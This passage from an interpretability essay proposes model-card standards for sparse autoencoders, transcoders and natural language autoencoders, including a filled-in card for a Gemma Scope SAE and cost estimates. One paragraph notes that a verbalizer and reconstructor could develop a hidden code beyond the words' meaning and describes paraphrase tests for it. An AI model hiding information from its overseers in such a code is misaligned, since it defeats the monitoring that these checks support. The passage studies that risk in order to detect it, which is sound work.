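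Authors may also copy standard wording without thinking about it. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from boilerplate. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, go further and reject a fixed checklist. Under their principles, researchers would consider how their measurements affect the result, whether the model uses the information they found, and what role that information plays, and would return to these questions as new evidence appeared. This is good advice for a research programme, but a release still needs a fixed set of facts that users can look up.

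A standard could also lock in poor metrics. Chanin warns that existing metrics may overstate how useful SAEs are in practice. A standard written in early 2025 and based on SAEBench might have required SCR and TPP, which Chanin's audit later found unfit for judging SAEs.

Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be easy to revise and that starting early would expose disagreements. They also expect general methods, such as steering, to outlast particular techniques. Their answer is strongest for basic disclosures such as the hook point, training text and formulas, which users will need whichever benchmark becomes popular. A standard could require those now and update its list of benchmarks later.

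Standards could also burden small teams or discourage unusual research. Lan and colleagues therefore propose minimal requirements and would remove any that researchers can't justify. If a team couldn't run a recommended check, its claims would be treated as more uncertain.

Writing a model card needn't take long. Liang and colleagues spent an average of 40 minutes on each detailed card of about 600 words, though they were documenting existing models without running new experiments. Extra seeds and frozen baselines can take many GPU-hours, so it would be reasonable to require disclosure from everyone but expect the tests that need more compute mainly from large teams or people making strong claims about the features.

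## What should a model card for a sparse autoencoder contain?

A useful model card for an SAE has three tiers of information: what people need to run the SAE, to interpret its figures, and to have before believing claims about its features. The card below is compiled from problems researchers have found, and nobody has adopted it as a standard.

Every release should complete the first two tiers. The third matters most when the developers claim that their latents match features. Other developers can write "not tested", but they shouldn't leave the line blank, because then readers can't tell whether nobody ran the test or the result was bad.

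### Tier 1: running the SAE

| Line | What to write | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Exact language model, weights file, SAE type, width, and k or thresholds | Using the SAE on an unsuitable version of the model, which gave Tawfeek an explained variance of −1008 |
| Hook point | Full hook name, and whether layer numbers start at 0 or 1 | Loading the SAE for the wrong layer, which often causes no error message |
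| Scaling and tokens | Any scaling constant, whether the weights already include it, context length and excluded tokens | Latents firing when they shouldn't |
| Licence | The licence for the SAE and the one for the language model | Assuming that one licence covers both |

Makers could also include a short self-test, which would take minutes to produce. It would give a sentence and the values of the latents that fire on its last token. A user who got different values would know that something was wrong, such as the layer, the scaling or a library setting.

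### Tier 2: interpreting the figures

| Line | What to write | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | The value and the formula | Treating a difference between formulas as a difference between SAEs |
| L0 | Measured mean and median | Mistaking a training target of 500 for a measured value of 1,151 |
| Delta loss | The original loss, the loss with the SAE, and the loss with a named type of ablation | Thinking that a loss recovered of 0.99 means almost no damage |
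| Dead latents | The number, the definition and the number of tokens checked | Treating the width as the number of working latents |
| Text | Training text; evaluation text, passage length, masked tokens and token count | Relying on a score of 0.88 from seven short texts when a longer test gives 0.19 |

Passage length matters because reconstruction error depends on a token's position. In SAEs for the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error was close to zero at the start of a text and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. In the residual stream, it then kept rising before gradually levelling off. The same SAE would therefore have a lower average error on 128-token passages than on 1,024-token passages.

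### Tier 3: supporting claims about features

| Line | What to write | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | Scores for SAEs with frozen or nearly frozen parts | Crediting training with a score that a partly random SAE can nearly match |
| Second seed | Share of latents that reappear, with the matching rule | Treating one run's latents as the model's only possible set of features |
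| Autointerp | Score, explainer, judge, number of latents, text and spread | Being impressed by 0.7, which a judge can reach by always answering "no" |
| Absorption or recall | How often latents miss cases that fit their labels | Concluding from a silent latent that the concept is absent |
| Known failures | Training faults, weak kinds of text and removed latents | Discovering a known problem the hard way |

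If a team can do only one extra training run, a second seed is probably a better choice than a random baseline. The second seed shows which individual latents reappear, which helps anyone who wants to study a particular latent. A random baseline only puts the SAE's overall scores in context.

### A filled-in card

The SAE that Neuronpedia lists as "12-gemmascope-res-16k" is a good test case because it comes from a well-documented suite. The entries below come from Neuronpedia's configuration and evaluation page and Lieberum and colleagues' technical report. "Blank" means neither source gives the information.

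| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Tier 1** | |
| Language model | Gemma 2 2B, base version |
| SAE | JumpReLU, 16,384 latents |
| Weights file | **Blank** |
| Hook point | blocks.12.hook_resid_post, counting layers from 0 |
| Scaling | None needed, because the weights include it |
| Tokens | Context length of 1,024; training excluded beginning, end and padding tokens |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 for the SAE; a separate custom licence for Gemma 2 |
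| **Tier 2** | |
| Training text | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text; 4 billion tokens |
| Explained variance | 0.75; formula **blank** |
| L0 | Mean of 80.47; median **blank** |
| Delta loss | 0.11 (from 2.94 to 3.05); loss of 12.44 with ablation; type of ablation **blank** |
| Dead latents | **Blank** |
| Evaluation text | **Blank** |
| Evaluation tokens | 409,600 for "reconstruction"; 4,096,000 for "sparsity/variance" |
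| **Tier 3** | |
| Random baseline | **Blank** |
| Second seed | **Blank** |
| Autointerp | 0.83 over 1,000 latents; explainer, judge and spread **blank** |
| Absorption | 0.08 on first letters; recall for other concepts **blank** |
| Known failures | **Blank** for this SAE |

Eight of the 19 lines are complete, five are partly blank and six are entirely blank. The missing weights file matters because Google DeepMind released several SAEs with different L0s for each layer and width, so a user would have to find the right one by matching its L0.

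Someone who knows SAEBench could guess some of the missing settings, such as zero ablation and GPT-4o mini as the judge. But Neuronpedia's page doesn't give the SAEBench version, which may determine the formula for explained variance. Lieberum and colleagues define FVU with the pooled formula, but they only plot their results and don't give a value for this SAE.

The second-seed line is blank because the whole suite used one seed. The random-baseline line can't be filled from existing work either. Korznikov and colleagues tested baselines at this layer, and their lowest L0, 80, is close to this SAE's. But their SAEs had 73,728 latents and were trained on only 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

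Neuronpedia includes a simpler baseline, which is probing on entries of the original activation. Probing accuracy is 0.76 with one latent and 0.65 with one entry of the original activation. With five of each, it is 0.88 and 0.78. This comparison needs no extra training, but a partly random SAE is a harder baseline to beat.

Three entries on the Neuronpedia page could mislead a reader who took them at face value:

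- The "Dataset" line names the Pile, which wasn't the training text. Someone might wrongly treat a test on the Pile as a test on familiar text.
- The page lists the architecture as "jumprelu" but the activation function as "relu". If a user applied an ordinary ReLU, latents would fire below their thresholds and L0 would rise.
- The reconstructions are on average 8% shorter than the activations, which looks like a shrinkage fault. But the relative reconstruction bias is 1.00, so making them all longer wouldn't reduce the error.

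The known-failures line could also include test results from related SAEs. The suite's weakness on multilingual text belongs there, although the test for Gemma 2 2B used SAEs with about 65,000 latents. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs for the base version of Gemma 2 2B also reconstructed the chat version's activations well. A card could mention both results, as long as it named the SAEs tested.

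### What the extra lines cost

Most of the card costs almost nothing. The training code already has the settings for the first tier, and one evaluation can produce all the figures in the second. The tests that require new SAEs are much more expensive:

| Lines | Extra work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| All of tier 1, training text and known failures | Copying settings and writing notes | Minutes to an hour |
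| Explained variance, L0, delta loss and dead latents | One evaluation | Part of a two-hour SAEBench run on a consumer GPU, after setup |
| Absorption and one autointerp score | More SAEBench tests | Part of the same run, plus fees for the judge |
| Spread of benchmark scores | Five evaluations with different seeds | About 10 H100 GPU-hours and $8 for the set of metrics that Chanin tested |
| Second seed | One more SAE | 12 A100 GPU-hours for 500 million tokens |
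| Random baselines | Three more SAEs | 36 A100 GPU-hours for 500 million tokens |

The last two estimates use Korznikov and colleagues' training time for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma Scope SAE in the example used eight times as many tokens but had 4.5 times fewer latents. Training a second seed would take about 21 A100 GPU-hours if training time depended only on the SAE's own calculations, and 96 if it depended only on running the language model to produce activations. The actual time is probably between the two.

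Wider SAEs take more compute. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch for an SAE with 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, Google's AI processors. At 4,096 tokens per batch, processing 8 billion tokens would take about 24 hours, not counting the time to produce the activations.

Training the second seed and the baselines at the same time as the main SAE costs less, because they can share activations. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them. They also built a server that let several training jobs read the same data. Storage is still a serious obstacle for small teams. For the example SAE, 4 billion activations of 2,304 numbers each would take about 34 tebibytes at 32-bit precision.

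Gemma Scope used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, and training a second seed for the whole suite would roughly double that. For a suite that large, a sensible minimum would be to train a second seed at one middle layer for each kind of hook point, and at more layers if the results differ.

### Reporting on hundreds of SAEs

Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels. Nobody would read a card with 2,000 rows. The developers could instead put the individual results in a machine-readable file, with one record per SAE. For the example, part of the record might look like this:

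```json
{
  "sae_id": "gemma-2-2b/12-gemmascope-res-16k",
  "weights_file": null,
  "hook_name": "blocks.12.hook_resid_post",
  "width": 16384,
  "l0_mean": 80.47,
  "explained_variance": 0.75,
  "explained_variance_formula": null,
  "loss_original": 2.94,
  "loss_with_sae": 3.05,
  "loss_ablated": 12.44,
  "dead_latents": null,
  "second_seed": "not_tested"
}
```

In the record, `null` means the value is missing and `not_tested` means nobody ran the test. It stores the three losses instead of a finished score so that users can calculate both delta loss and loss recovered. At about 500 bytes each, 2,000 records would take up about a megabyte.

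The evaluation code should write this file directly, because copying values by hand can cause errors like those in the Gemma Scope 2 card, where an example for one model still described another.

The card itself then needs only the median, the range and the name of the worst SAE for each hook point and width. The median alone could hide a failed run, such as the Gemma-4-E2B SAE that ended training with an L0 of 11,375. The card should also list which SAEs had the more resource-intensive tests, so that readers don't assume those results cover the whole suite.

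### Changes for transcoders

A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so its card needs to list two hook points. Most other lines stay the same, but some figures have a different meaning. Explained variance compares the error with the variance of the layer's *output*, and delta loss measures the increase in the model's loss from replacing the layer's whole calculation.

A transcoder has to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, which is harder than an SAE's task of reconstructing the output from the output itself. In Lieberum and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, transcoders raised the loss more than MLP SAEs with the same L0. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found the opposite. Lieberum and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including differences between the language models and errors in either team's code. A card should therefore not present one type's delta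 loss as a standard for the other.

The card should also describe scaling in more detail. The Gemma Scope transcoders read the input just after a normalisation step, and they require the user to move that step's learned multipliers into the MLP's weights. A user who loads the language model in the ordinary way would pass vectors with wrongly scaled entries to the transcoder. Lieberum and colleagues prevent this by publishing the exact loading code, and such code belongs in the first tier of the card.

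For the third tier, Korznikov and colleagues say that their frozen baselines would also work for transcoders, but they haven't tested this.

### Changes for natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). An NLA is a pair of language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a written explanation, and the reconstructor uses only that text to reconstruct the activation. Both first learn from summaries written by Claude, then train together to reduce the reconstruction error.

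An NLA has no latents, so L0, width and dead latents don't apply. The table shows what could replace the SAE lines, and what appears on the card for one of the released verbalizers, kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*:

| SAE line | NLA equivalent | On the released card? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and licence | Both models and their licences | Names both, but licence only for the verbalizer |
| Hook point | Layer that supplies the activation | Yes |
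| Scaling | Size of the activation given to the verbalizer | No, but links to the code |
| L0 and width | Maximum length of an explanation | No |
| Explained variance | Value, formula, normalisation and evaluation text | 0.752, on the training set |
| Delta loss | Loss after substituting the reconstruction | No |
| Autointerp | Share of false claims, by type of claim | No |
| Random baseline | Score with a separately trained reconstructor | No |
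| Second seed | Agreement between explanations from two runs | No |

The scaling line matters because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer is sensitive to the size of its input activation. They also rescale every activation to the same length before calculating explained variance, so their values of 0.6 to 0.8 aren't comparable with an SAE's score on ordinary activations.

kitft's *NLA Models* collection also includes pairs for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. The card for the largest Gemma verbalizer, *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av*, gives an explained variance of 0.763 on the training set. The paper gives 0.71 for an NLA on the same language model, and the card doesn't explain the difference.

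Neither verbalizer card includes a score on held-out text or a rate of false claims. The paper examines false claims, but its detailed analysis uses an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. In that analysis, claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about specific details, such as quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable.

Users can't assume that the same error rates apply to the released models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims on Claude models stayed roughly flat during training. But in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) reports that on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, the same basic method increasingly adds unsupported details as training continues.

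High explained variance doesn't show that an explanation is accurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. In a supporting experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers trained one natural language autoencoder on plausible summaries and another on deliberately implausible ones. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, but a judge model rated only 7.6% and 0.7% of their claims plausible, respectively.

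A reconstructor and the verbalizer it trained with could also, in principle, develop a code that carries information beyond the ordinary meaning of the words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, translating them into French and shuffling their points. Explained variance fell only slightly, so they found little evidence of a hidden code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes between scores from the reconstructor that trained with the verbalizer and scores from an independent one. A card should do the same, and should also report the results of paraphrasing.

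*Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA*, an independent release by the user ceselder, already documents its reconstruction score better. In the model card, ceselder names the variance baseline and warns that another common choice would raise the score by about 10 percentage points. The reported score is about 51–55% on held-out text and 44% on training text. According to ceselder, the held-out score is probably higher because the test has only 20 prompts, which happen to be easier than average, and the uncertainty is about 5 points. A separate machine-readable file records the layer, scaling and prompt templates.

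Repeating an NLA's training takes far more compute than training a second SAE. For Gemma 3 27B, the joint training stage alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Most teams therefore can't realistically train a second seed, but they could still check a sample of explanations for false claims. The NLA generates about 500 tokens per activation, and a language model can compare the claims in them with the original text without further training.
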